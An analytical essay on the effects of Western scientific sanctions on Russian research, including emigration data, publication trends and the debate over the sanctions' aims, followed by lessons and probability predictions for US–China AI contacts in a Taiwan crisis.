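Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) estimated that about 2,500 scientists had left Russia since the invasion. It used ORCID profiles, which researchers fill in themselves. Many researchers never create a profile or take years to update theirs, so the true number was probably higher.

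Official Russian statistics cited by HSE ISSEK instead show a net inflow of people with advanced research degrees, 188 in 2022 and 324 in 2023. These figures include degree holders who don't do research. They probably also miss people who went abroad without telling the authorities, which many of those who left in 2022 had good reason to do. The estimates based on publications are more credible on this point, since scientists who find jobs abroad normally list their new employer on their papers.

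Ding estimates a much higher number, more than 5,500 departures in 2023 alone. This figure does not subtract arrivals and covers only people who had published in Russia before 2014. In the same year, more than 1,600 scholars left Ukraine, which has a much smaller research community.

To test whether the war caused the increase, Ding used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before an event, then estimates how far the numbers jump at the event and how much the trend changes afterwards. Ding placed breaks in 2014 and 2022. For Russia, there was no significant jump in 2014, but annual departures then grew by an extra 697 each year. In 2022, departures jumped by 3,294 and their annual growth rose by a further 2,929. For Ukraine, departures jumped by 1,120 in 2022 and their annual growth rose by 2,909.

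These coefficients are less precise than they look. The data end in 2023, so the model estimates both the jump and the new trend from only two years, and a line fits any two points perfectly. The apparent acceleration after 2022 is just the difference between 2022 and 2023. Ding also moved the break to 2023 to allow for publication delays, but that leaves only one year of data after the break, which is too little to separate a jump from a trend.

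The coefficients are also hard to reconcile with the number of departures. Under Ding's definitions, the jump plus two years of the extra trend puts 2023 departures about 9,150 above the earlier trend. If only about 5,500 scholars left that year, the number expected from the earlier trend would have to be negative.

Ding's definition of a departed scholar is also a problem. The formula includes only people whose addresses from 2014 onwards are all outside Russia. Taken literally, it excludes a physicist who published from Moscow until 2021 and fled in 2022, even though the study is meant to count such people. Elsewhere, Ding describes recording each scholar in the year they permanently left, so the formula may not be the rule that produced the results. Ding does warn against treating the results as proof of cause and effect, and reports that departures began to rise around 2020.

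Ding also found over 60,000 fewer active scholars in Russia in 2023 than in 2021. Most of those who dropped out of the count did not emigrate. Scholars count as active only in years when they publish, and nobody whose first paper appeared after 2013 can enter the group to replace those who retire.

Some institutions lost a much larger share of their researchers than the country as a whole. T-invariant found that 22% of researchers at MIPT had emigrated, many times the national rate that Lovakov found. MIPT specialises in the fields that Lovakov found were hit hardest.

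Russian co-authorship shifted towards China, but emigration showed no similar shift. Lovakov found that most emigrants went to established destinations such as Germany, the United States and Switzerland. Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan became more important as destinations, but there was no significant increase for China or India. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, the number of researchers moving to Israel rose by 175% after the invasion, while moves to Britain, France and the United States each fell by over 20%.

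Scientists who leave Russia do not always keep their professional standing. Ding found that in most host countries, Russian emigrants appeared less often as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate who led the work. They may have joined other people's research groups instead of running their own.

### What caused the decline

Russian policy explains much of the fall in output and much of the earlier growth. HSE ISSEK counted 39,700 Russian papers in Scopus in 2010 and 129,000 in 2021, a rise of 225% while world output grew by about 60%. During those years the government funded universities to publish in internationally indexed journals and set targets for doing so, but it dropped the targets soon after the invasion.

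Russia's share of all Scopus papers then fell from 3.9% to 3% within a year, according to Re: Russia (2024). Experiments usually take many months to reach print, so lost equipment and cancelled projects can hardly explain most of such a quick fall. More likely, many scientists stopped writing the papers and conference reports they had produced mainly to meet targets.

Russian state funding for civilian science also fell, to 0.36% of national product, its lowest level in 15 years, according to www1.ru's *Russia spends 6 times less on science than Israel* (2026). United24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, put the 2021 figure at 0.47%. Alexander Nozik, a physicist at MIPT, told Science|Business that the fall in collaboration could be "more about resources, not about ideology".

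The government has since built its own system for ranking journals. *The international component of the Unified State Register of Scholarly Publication Channels* (Kochetkov, 2026) found that the 2026 version grades foreign journals on a combination of scientific visibility and geographical, political and legal criteria. Kochetkov also co-wrote the *Scientometrics* study. The list is too recent to explain the fall after 2022, but it could affect where Russians publish from now on.

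Publication lag, by contrast, makes the early figures look better than the situation was, because many joint papers from 2022 and 2023 came from projects that began before the invasion. Russian authors published 100,900 papers in Scopus journals in 2024, 8% fewer than in 2023 and 24% fewer than in 2021, according to United24 Media. Science|Business reported that joint papers with Europe and the United States were still falling three years after the invasion.

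Russia's measured rate of international collaboration depends on the choice of database more than the studies suggest. If Vedomosti's count of 19,299 international papers and United24 Media's total of 100,900 cover the same kinds of publication, the rate in Scopus was about 19% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found about 40% in Web of Science, probably because Scopus includes many more papers with only Russian authors. The rate can therefore change when a database adds or drops Russian journals, even if scientists collaborate as much as before.

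The timing of database updates can also distort the rate. The *Scientometrics* study reported that Web of Science apparently adds many papers from Russian journals in December, which lowers the rate for that month. The study's data were last updated in February 2024, so the latest months may lack domestic papers that would have lowered the rate.

OpenAlex has a different weakness. Hladchenko reports that about 30% of its authors each year have incomplete address information, and that the share has risen substantially in recent years. Hladchenko reduced the problem by using only papers that had been cited, but this removes many of the newest papers. Ding argues that missing addresses do not affect the time-series results as long as their share does not change at the same time as the breaks, but the recent rise could be such a change.

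Emigration can make collaboration look stronger than it is. When a chemist moves from Kazan to Leipzig and finishes papers with former colleagues, the database records German–Russian collaboration where it would once have recorded domestic work. The measured rate of international collaboration rises, although Russia has lost a chemist and nobody has found a new foreign partner. These papers reflect real ties, but between people who already knew each other.

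None of this explains why papers with Western countries fell so much faster than papers with China. If total output fell by 24%, as in Scopus, and the American share fell from 10.1% to 6.7%, joint papers with Americans halved. The general decline would account for about half of that loss. Some of the remaining loss would have happened without the war, but in Ding's data the Western European share fell more than three times as fast after 2021 as before.

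The remaining loss could be due to Western sanctions or to Russia's pressure on scientists to avoid "unfriendly" countries. Comparing Germany with the United States offers a clue, because Russia treats both as unfriendly, but Germany imposed stricter restrictions and its collaboration with Russia fell more. Germany's share of Russian papers fell by 46% and the American share by 34%, and RIC fell with Germany but not with the United States. However, this compares only two countries, and Germany had more collaboration to lose because it had shared more large facilities with Russia.

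## What the cuts were meant to achieve and the dispute over their effects

Publication counts show how much collaboration Russia lost, but not whether the loss served a purpose. Few of the governments and institutions that imposed scientific sanctions said what they expected them to achieve. Krasnyak and Ruffini make this complaint in *Science Diplomacy and Scientific Sanctions against Russia* (2025), contrasting the scientific sanctions with the economic ones, which Western governments openly said were meant to weaken Russia's economy and deprive its army of resources. They mention one exception, the UK government, which said it wanted to "negatively impact the Russian state". Their complaint is largely fair, although Krasnyak teaches at a Moscow university and the article appeared in a Moscow journal.

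Supporters have given four main reasons for the cuts: to condemn the invasion, to deny Russia useful technology, to press Russian institutions and scientists to oppose the war, and to show solidarity with Ukraine. Each aim requires different evidence of success. A condemnation only has to be heard, but a measure meant to hold back weapons research has failed if the research continues as before.

### Condemning the invasion

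The best argument for a public break was Russian university leaders' public support for the war. On 4 March 2022 the Russian Union of Rectors, which represents more than 700 rectors and university presidents, published a letter backing it. In the machine translation in ICA's *Support by the Russian Union of Rectors (RUR) for the Russian Invasion*, the rectors call it "very important these days to support our country, our army" and the president, and list instilling patriotism in the young among their main duties. More than 150 university heads signed, including those of Moscow State University, St Petersburg State University and the Higher School of Economics. Two days earlier the Russian Union of Rectors (2022) had adopted a milder statement, which also defended the invasion but urged universities not to break their international ties.

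The European University Association suspended 12 Russian members whose rectors had signed the letter, until they came into line with European values, according to *12 Russian universities have been suspended from participating in the European Association*. Rik Van de Walle, then rector of Ghent University, told Times Higher Education that cooperating with institutions that serve the Russian regime or army, "forced or not", was "simply impossible". The letter cannot have caused the first cuts, because Germany, MIT and the European Commission had already acted, but it mattered more to universities that were still hesitating.

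Ukrainian scholars wanted a complete boycott. Lviv University asked its foreign partners to break off all academic contact with Russian institutions and to have the rectors who signed put on sanctions lists. At the start of the invasion Dmytro Chumachenko, a Ukrainian researcher, published a longer list of demands:

- cut Russian citizens and institutions off from citation databases and publishers' materials;
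- exclude researchers at Russian institutions from international grants and exchanges;
- boycott conferences held in Russia;
- stop indexing research published in Russia;
- bar Russian citizens from editing or reviewing for international journals.

Some of these demands are broader than the measures Western governments took, because they apply to Russian citizens and so would also cover a Russian who had worked in Paris for twenty years.

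*Sanctions against russian science* (Plastun, Vorontsova and Makarenko, 2024) reviews the arguments for and against sanctions. The three economists are openly partisan. They spell "russia" in lowercase throughout and conclude that the case for sanctions is stronger. They still present substantial evidence that state institutions serve the war. The presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences issued a statement supporting the war, and the Academy's president, Gennady Krasnikov, joined Russia's Security Council. The Academy's Institute of Russian History produced a textbook that justifies the invasion. Some Russian authors also describe occupied Ukrainian regions as Russian in international journals. On this view, a foreign partner makes the Russian state look more respectable even if the joint project is unrelated to the war.

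The most organised opposition came from the Science4Peace Forum, which scientists from DESY and CERN founded in March 2022 after protesting to DESY's directorate about its sanctions. Its members call the cuts collective punishment. Albrecht and colleagues object that institutions were sanctioned for their location, not for anything their staff had done. Physicists in Moscow lost as much whether they condemned or supported the war, while researchers elsewhere who supported it lost nothing.

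Van de Walle's phrase "forced or not" raises the central issue in this dispute. If the rectors signed under pressure, the letter is good evidence that their universities cannot act independently of the state, which is a reason to avoid agreements with them, but it is no evidence of what their staff believe. Personal sanctions on the signatories, which Lviv University also asked for, would avoid holding staff responsible for the letter. Western governments have imposed such sanctions on some rectors.

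Governments answered the charge of collective punishment by saying they had cut ties with institutions, not individuals. Individual scientists still reported effects. In a poll by Dezhina and Nefedova of 1,967 highly productive Russian scientists, cited by Plastun and colleagues, about a fifth said foreign colleagues had refused to write a paper with them, and almost as many said organisers abroad had turned them away from an event. A third of respondents said international journals had refused their articles, although authors can rarely tell a boycott from an ordinary rejection. Experiences also varied by country. A Russian researcher in Slovenia told Index on Censorship that he had met no prejudice there or in France, but that some German institutions forbade official invitations to Russian scientists.

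Sánchez Bachiller looked for a less visible penalty by comparing citations to papers with at least one Russia-based author with citations to other papers in the same journal issue. After the war began, citations to the Russian papers fell by an average of 6% relative to the others. Some scientists may have stopped citing Russian colleagues in protest. But Russians probably cite one another more than foreigners do, so the general fall in Russian output could explain part of the drop.

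*A Science4Peace initiative* (Ali, Barone and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to keep individual ties without official partnerships. Experiments could print authors' names without their employers, conferences could let people take part online, and international summer schools could admit students from any country. The paper also proposes that excluded physicists keep their access to CERN through JINR, but Ukrainian critics regard this route as a loophole that CERN should close.

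Another objection is that research organisations were following government strategy rather than deciding for themselves. Joybrato Mukherjee, president of the German Academic Exchange Service, wrote that its foreign policy on science had to follow the strategy of the German government and the EU. In the collection by Albrecht and colleagues, the historian Sonja Brentjes replies that the German constitution protects the freedom of research, and that German research organisations did not all accept following the government in this way during the Cold War. If a university condemns an invasion because its ministry told it to, the condemnation also conveys less about what its own scholars think.

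Many scholars agreed with the cuts. In an online survey by Science|Business, nearly 70% of 240 self-identified researchers wanted some form of sanctions on scientific relations with Russia, and 21% did not. Respondents chose to take part, so the result is only a rough guide to opinion.

The cuts succeeded as a condemnation in that Russian scientists could hardly miss them, but this aim cannot justify all of them. DESY could have made its view of the war plain by ending official agreements. Blocking finished papers delayed publication for their authors, including Germans, and added little to the condemnation.

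### Denying Russia useful technology

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, wanted the sanctions to sharply erode Russia's economic base and end any prospect of modernising it. The US Treasury sanctioned branches of the Russian Academy of Sciences in 2023, partly because they had tried to acquire American goods to support the Russian military.

Russian laboratories depended on foreign suppliers. Plastun and colleagues report that Russia imported $2.8 billion worth of research equipment in 2020, and that in early 2022 foreign companies were winning up to 80% of tenders to equip its universities and institutes. Sergei Kiselev, a geneticist at the Academy, estimated that the life sciences relied on Western reagents for at least 90% of their needs.

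Physicists in the Science4Peace Forum reply that their field carried little risk. Alexander Glazov of DESY argues that Russian scientists who work on military projects do not publish in open journals, so joint papers in particle physics reveal nothing sensitive. His argument applies better to published results than to skills, which critics such as Hryn'ova worry about more.

The poll of productive scientists suggests that ending partnerships did less to deny Russia technology than other measures. Of those polled, 57.5% reported reduced access to libraries and digital resources, 51.6% to reagents and materials, and 48.1% to foreign software, equipment and databases. Only 15.2% said foreign colleagues had excluded them from a joint project. Export controls, payment problems and the decisions of publishers and suppliers caused most of the shortages. A government that wanted only to deny Russia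 technology could have kept export controls and still allowed joint research in fields such as botany.

Plastun and colleagues say the sanctions are working because Russia now has fewer papers, citations, conferences, projects and grants. These declines measure harm to Russian science, and much of that harm has other causes. They show that the policy achieved this aim only if the harm also affected the war effort, and the review's own evidence on that is discouraging. Krasnikov claimed that Russian scientists had quickly developed new materials for soldiers' body armour during the war. He had an incentive to boast, but military research at MIPT has also continued.

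The cuts are more likely to have weakened military research through emigration, since physics and computer science lost the most people. Plastun and colleagues count this brain drain as a point in favour of sanctions. Western governments were inconsistent, however, because their visa refusals and security checks kept out some of the experimental physicists they should most have wanted to leave Russia.

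Opponents of the cuts fear the opposite effect. Altmann and colleagues write that scientists whom CERN excluded "may now be motivated to engage in military research". John Ellis gave a similar warning in 2023, though neither source cites figures or a specific case.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the cuts weakened or strengthened Russian military research. Doing so would require tracking whether people from cancelled projects moved into or out of arms work, and Russia keeps that kind of employment secret.

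The policy also harmed Western science, though Plastun and colleagues consider the harm small. They call Russia's importance to world science a myth, pointing out that only eight of the 6,835 researchers on a 2023 list of the most cited scientists gave a Russian institution as their main employer. That is a fair point about eminent individuals, but climate scientists needed Russia for its permafrost, regardless of how often its researchers were cited.

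### Pressing Russian scientists to oppose the war

Anne Borg, rector of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, called the freeze on cooperation a peaceful weapon that had proved effective in the past. Supporters of the freeze hoped that Russians who lost foreign money, travel and prestige would turn against the war, or at least stop publicly endorsing it.

T-invariant's *Open letter of Russian scientists and science journalists against the war* (2022) appeared in the last days of February, before most of the cuts. Its signatories held Russia entirely responsible for the war and demanded an immediate end to it. They also wrote that "Russia has doomed itself to international isolation", and that they could not do research normally without the trust of colleagues abroad. Both sides of the dispute can use the letter, because it shows that the cuts hit opponents of the war, but also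 that some of those opponents expected to be isolated and blamed their own government.

T-invariant's *Special academic operation* (2024) counts almost 9,000 signatories, some of whom lived outside Russia. The signatories included 83 of the Academy's 1,905 members (4.4%) and several directors of research institutes, but no Russian rectors. T-invariant concludes that university administrators are more loyal to the government than the heads of research institutes are. Western measures rarely treated universities and institutes differently, because the state owns most of both.

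Ukrainian writers emphasise how few people signed. Nazarovets and Teixeira da Silva put the signatories at about 2% of Russian scientists. On 2 March 2022 Ukraine's National Research Foundation emailed 49,000 Russian researchers and asked them to condemn the invasion, and only 12% of the replies were supportive or neutral. That figure covers only people who replied, and a Russian scientist who agreed had good reason not to say so in an email to an institution in a country at war with Russia.

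Some signatories later came under pressure from the FSB and their employers for speaking out. At one regional institute where more than 20 employees had signed, FSB officers interviewed all of them, and court proceedings followed. The proceedings went on for months until the time limit expired, and nobody had to pay a fine. Much depended on institute directors, some of whom protected their staff while others passed the pressure on. At St Petersburg State University, a linguist told T-invariant that the Faculty of Liberal Arts and Sciences had not renewed the contracts of anyone who had signed. The physicist Andrey Seryakov, who had worked on projects at CERN and Dubna, also lost his job at the university. He said that the FSB had demanded the dismissal of people who took part in a voting campaign run by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and that four of about a dozen non-teaching researchers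 in his laboratory had to leave. Despite the pressure, most signatories kept their names on the letter.

Foreign sanctions were a weak threat compared with punishment at home. A scientist who spoke out risked losing a job and perhaps going to prison, and would still have been barred from EU projects as an employee of a Russian state institute. The cuts also came with few conditions that a Russian institute could meet to have them lifted. Krasnyak and Ruffini note that Western countries never agreed on when to lift them, and Albrecht and colleagues complain that nobody had a clear exit strategy. The university association's suspension was unusual in setting a condition, but a rector could hardly have met it without defying the government.

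The EU research grants that Russia stood to lose were also small. Kurt Deketelaere, who led a league of European research universities, contrasted them with the hundreds of millions that Europe was paying Gazprom, the Russian state gas company.

There is no evidence that the scientific cuts changed Russian policy on the war. Their separate effect would be almost impossible to detect, because they came alongside thousands of economic and personal sanctions. In *Debating academic boycotts and cooperation in the context of Russia's war*, Kangas, Mäkinen and colleagues discuss how a boycott might change policy indirectly, by disturbing Russia's "ontological security", roughly a country's stable sense of what it is. This is a theory, and nobody has yet measured whether the cuts had this effect.

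Russian universities have moved closer to the state. According to T-invariant (2026), science and education are, for the first time since the Soviet collapse, key instruments in the Kremlin's effort to stay in power. An administrator at a large Moscow university said in 2024 that the university had at first tried to keep its Western contacts and the staff who had gone abroad, but gave up and turned to Asia once it saw that both sides were building "iron walls". This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that isolation weakened some of the people who wanted to keep their universities open to the West. The Russian government's repression also weakened them, and no study separates the two effects.

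### Showing solidarity with Ukraine

Russian attacks have damaged Ukrainian science far more than sanctions have damaged Russian science. During the day on 28 September 2026, a jet-powered drone hit a three-storey building of the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine in central Kyiv. The strike partly destroyed the second and third floors, according to NV's *Two floors of National Academy of Sciences building destroyed* (2026). At least two people died, according to Meduza's *Russian drone strike sets a building belonging to Ukraine's National Academy* (2026). CBS News reported that the same wave of strikes hit apartment buildings, offices and data centres.

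Russia has damaged more than 4,650 educational institutions since the full-scale invasion began, according to *Reminiscent of 11 September at World Trade Center* (Mukhina, 2026). Plastun and colleagues cite estimates that Ukraine has lost a fifth of its research capacity and that 17% of its scientists have left the field. A Ukrainian scientist whose laboratory is in ruins will find it hard to accept that European colleagues should keep working as usual with institutes whose leaders endorse the war.

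Six research organisations from France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which together employ 135,000 people, condemned the strike on the Academy in a joint statement, according to CNRS's *The G6 Condemns the Attacks on the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). By then they had few official ties with Russia left to cut.

The Science4Peace Forum argues that excluding Russians has not helped Ukrainian colleagues. Helping them directly does not require excluding Russians. Britain, for instance, offered Ukrainian researchers fellowships that covered salary, research and living costs for up to two years. The £3 million the UK government first set aside for researchers at risk was much less than the value of the Russia-linked grants UKRI had paused. If practical help had been the main purpose, this funding would have mattered more than pausing the grants.

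But institutions sometimes had to choose between Russians and Ukrainians. Glazov, who opposes the cuts, acknowledges that Ukraine boycotted or threatened to boycott events that admitted Russians, and calls this understandable. An organiser who invited both could end up with only the Russians. Large experiments such as Belle II kept members from both countries, which suggests that people who already depend on each other's work find it easier to take part together than conference guests do. Nobody appears to have measured whether Ukrainian scientists gained anything from the exclusion of Russians apart from moral support.

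### Whether surviving contacts helped diplomacy

Critics also object that the cuts closed channels that East and West had kept open during the Cold War. This overstates how open those channels were, because the US National Academy of Sciences partially boycotted Soviet science in 1980. But that boycott still allowed individual visits, and it was much narrower than DESY's ban on joint papers.

Gerson Sher, the veteran of American–Soviet scientific exchanges, takes a position between the two camps. He told Physics Today that he believed "passionately in cooperation as a tool of diplomacy and a benefit for science", but he accepts the break with Russia because, unlike the Cold War, this is "a hot war". That distinction is imperfect, since the Soviet Union fought a hot war in Afghanistan during the Cold War. The 2022 invasion differed in that its victims included many of the West's own scientific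 partners, such as Ukrainian physicists who worked on the same experiments at CERN as the Russians.

Götz Neuneck also sees merit on both sides. He is a German member of the Pugwash movement, which has brought together scientists from hostile countries for decades. In the collection by Albrecht and colleagues, he warns scientists against being naive about military uses of their work and expects Russian scientists not to defend the war. But he considers scientific sanctions counterproductive in the long run, and wants governments to keep reviewing the damage and reverse the cuts quickly when conditions allow. Meanwhile, he argues, Western scientists should talk to Russians about how the war could end.

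The historical evidence that such contacts help is mostly anecdotal. Ellis writes that conversations during a visit to CERN in the 1980s helped delegates to a Reagan–Gorbachev summit break a deadlock. He gives no details, and if his account is right, having a quiet place to meet in Geneva helped at least as much as joint physics did. Albrecht and colleagues also cite SESAME, an X-ray source in Jordan whose members include Iran, Israel and the Palestinians. It shows that people from hostile countries can run a laboratory together, but not that this improves relations between their governments.

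The contacts that survived after 2022 have a similar record. The space station gave the heads of NASA and Roscosmos a reason to meet, and the Arctic Council's experts resumed their video calls. Neither contact is known to have produced a Russian concession over Ukraine or a step towards a ceasefire. No study appears to have tested whether the surviving scientific ties carried useful messages between governments or prevented a misunderstanding. If they did, the people involved may have had good reason not to disclose it.

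## What the Russian record predicts for US–China AI contact

It is unclear whether the scientific ties that survived 2022 helped diplomacy, but the reasons they survived are clearer. The table compares nine ties between Russia and the West on five conditions that also matter for contact between American and Chinese AI researchers and officials.

| Tie | Who could end it | Legal form and expiry | Mutual physical dependence | Closeness to military use | Could technical work be kept apart from politics? | Outcome |
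|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Skoltech | MIT alone | Contract to about the end of 2024 | None | Disputed | Hardly, as the Russian state paid for Skoltech | MIT gave notice in a day |
| Horizon 2020 projects | European Commission | Grant agreement for each project | Little | Varied | Hardly, as most partners were state bodies | Payments stopped in about a week, participation in six |
| eROSITA telescope | Germany or Russia | Joint mission of two space agencies | High, but no lives at stake | Low | Yes | Germany switched it off in two days |
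| CERN and Russian institutes | Two-thirds of CERN's members, or Russia | Five-year agreement, renewing automatically | Moderate | Low | Partly | Ended after 33 months |
| CERN and JINR | Two-thirds of CERN's members, or JINR | Five-year agreement, renewing automatically | Moderate | Disputed | Partly | Renewed to 2030, with restrictions |
| Arctic Council working groups | Any state could stop attending | Declaration without an expiry date | Data from Russian territory | Military security excluded | Yes | Paused for three months, then resumed in stages |
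| International Space Station | Any partner, at great risk | Separate commitments by each partner; in July 2026 Russia extended its own from 2028 to 2030 | Complete, with lives at stake | Low | Yes | Continued |
| ITER | Russia could leave, but nobody could expel it | Treaty to 2042 | Falling as parts arrive | Low | Yes | Continued |
| Individual co-authorship | Either author, and often their employers | None | None | Varied | Usually | Fell, but survived |

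Ties that one party could end alone were cut first. Where many states had to agree, the outcome depended on the default if they did not. CERN's agreement with JINR renewed because too few members voted to end it, and ITER's treaty stays in force unless every member agrees to end it early.

Physical dependence protected a tie only when breaking it would have immediately endangered people. The German telescope depended on the Russian satellite that carried it, and Russian astronomers wanted its data, but Germany could safely switch the telescope off. Shutting down a space station with people aboard would have put the crew in danger.

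The cases are less informative about technology with military uses. The official ties that survived were all in fields with little direct military value, at least on paper, so they don't show what happens to official cooperation on a technology that both armies want. A closer precedent is from 1980, when the US National Academy of Sciences exempted arms-control talks from its partial boycott of Soviet science. The participants were discussing how to limit weapons, and did not have to share anything that would help the other side build them. The same reasoning could justify an exemption for meetings on AI safety, but not for joint work on AI models.

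### US–China contact in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have resumed talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round under President Biden. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first session in the United States that September, during trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both points from the Chinese side.

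It is not clear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin, in a caption to an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the round as scheduled for that month.

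After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

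The incident channel is equally vague. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides still had to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what to do if one of them failed to report. They also needed a common definition of a serious loss of control over a model. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said there had been too little time in September to discuss specifics.

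China's commerce ministry treats the AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations, so a trade dispute could stop it even without a crisis over Taiwan. In September the US and Chinese leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The talks started in a hostile atmosphere, which suggests they can withstand some friction. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that the United States had sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The summit went ahead despite these sanctions and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

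Longer-standing official ties mostly exclude AI. The two governments have had a science and technology agreement since 1979. They let it lapse in August 2024 and renewed it that December for five years, backdated to August. The new version covers basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, a provision in US budget laws, has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies that the activity poses no security risk. This helps explain why the two countries have no shared project like the International Space Station to keep them cooperating. NASA could still exchange orbital data with China's space agency in 2021 to keep their Mars spacecraft from colliding.

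Europe has also started to close its programmes to China. At the end of 2025 the European Commission announced that it would exclude Chinese universities from roughly half of Horizon Europe, particularly research on health, digital technologies and civil security, according to Hladchenko. The Commission cited security and dual-use concerns. The EU kept funding Russian institutes until March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, but it is restricting Chinese participation without an invasion. It would therefore have much less funding to withdraw in a Taiwan crisis.

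American chip controls are tightening too. The most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. In November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. China is also limiting its own dependence. Bessent said it had placed few H200 orders. Writing in May in the Stanford DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute observed that Beijing was slow to approve purchases because some officials feared relying on American technology.

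Conference organisers have sometimes applied sanctions more strictly than the law required. In 2019 the IEEE, an American engineering society, barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers, but reversed the decision within days after consulting the Commerce Department. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, announced rules that would have shut out authors from many Chinese institutions on US government lists. NeurIPS narrowed the rules after Chinese scientific bodies threatened a boycott. Chinese researchers could put pressure on a conference in a way Russians never could, because it would lose a large part of its programme without them.

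Ties between individual American and Chinese scientists remain extensive but are weakening. American scientists still write more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country. RIC between the two countries peaked in 2016 and then fell, while RIC between Britain and China rose. The Pentagon's 2026 funding list, which covers Chinese as well as Russian institutions, may also discourage some joint work between American and Chinese scientists.

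Unofficial dialogue has continued throughout. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Some Chinese participants would find an American venue difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States.

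### Ten predictions for a crisis over Taiwan

"Near-war" here means China blockades or attacks Taiwan and the United States arms Taiwan without fighting China directly. "War" means American and Chinese forces are fighting each other. Each period starts on the first day of the blockade or attack. The percentages are rough judgements, and the Russian cases support some of them much better than others.

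| Period | Prediction | Near-war | War | Russian case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Either government suspends the AI dialogue within two weeks | 90% | 98% | Britain's science dialogue with Moscow |
| Days | Washington suspends licences for advanced AI chips within two weeks | 85% | 97% | Technology export controls |
| Days | A leading American university gives notice to a Chinese partner within two weeks | 75% | 95% | MIT and Skoltech |
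| Months | The White House tells agencies to start no new projects with Chinese state institutions within six months | 80% | 95% | Guidance of June 2022 |
| Months | The science and technology agreement ends, or expires in August 2029 without renewal | 75% | 95% | CERN and Russian institutes |
| Months | The EU excludes Chinese public bodies from its whole research programme within a year | 45% | 70% | EU decision of April 2022 |
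| Months | US–China papers in the third full year are at least a third below their pre-crisis number | 65% | 90% | Russian–American co-authorship |
| Possible survival | Neither government has formally closed the incident channel after six months | 70% | 40% | Arctic Council |
| Possible survival | AI researchers from both countries hold an unofficial dialogue, in person or online, within a year | 80% | 45% | Arms-control talks of 1981 |
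| Possible survival | Most major AI journals and conferences still accept papers from Chinese institutions not under financial sanctions after a year | 85% | 60% | Journals' refusal to boycott Russian authors |

**Days.** China has cut off official dialogues over Taiwan before. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taipei on 2 August 2022. Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation with the United States in five other areas, including climate change. A blockade would be far more serious than a visit. Bessent would also be poorly placed to keep the AI talks going, because his department would be drawing up financial sanctions against China at the same time.

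Suspending chip licences would be easy but might not change much. China has ordered few H200s, and Nvidia relies on factories in Taiwan, so a blockade of the island would cut supplies to both American and Chinese buyers.

A university that still had a Chinese partnership could end it as quickly as MIT ended its Russian one. Georgia Tech decided in 2024 to leave its joint institute in Shenzhen, and the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University in January 2025. Other universities may end theirs before any crisis, which is why the near-war figure is only 75%.

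The White House took fifteen weeks to write its guidance on scientific ties with Russia. It could adapt that text for China much faster, although American agencies and universities have far more projects with China to sort through.

The US–China science and technology agreement is easier to end than CERN's agreements were, because it lapses unless both governments renew it. They missed the deadline in 2024, when there was no military crisis. The prediction applies only to a crisis that begins before August 2029.

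Of the seven predicted cuts, the EU's is the least certain. The Commission ended Russian participation after evidence of mass killings near Kyiv, when EU governments had already agreed on broad economic sanctions. Many of those governments would hesitate to break with China, a much larger trading partner, especially over Taiwan, which they do not recognise as a state. They might instead extend the existing exclusion to a few more fields.

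The threshold for co-authorship is based on the fall in the share of Russian papers with American co-authors. The number of joint papers fell further, but partly because Russian science as a whole declined, and Chinese science might not. The prediction uses the third year because papers take time to be published.

Fear of their own governments could also lead both American and Chinese scientists to reduce contact. Russian scientists mainly feared their own security service. American scientists with Chinese colleagues remember the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 and prosecuted several academics, often unsuccessfully. In a war, either government could find a phone call suspicious that now seems harmless.

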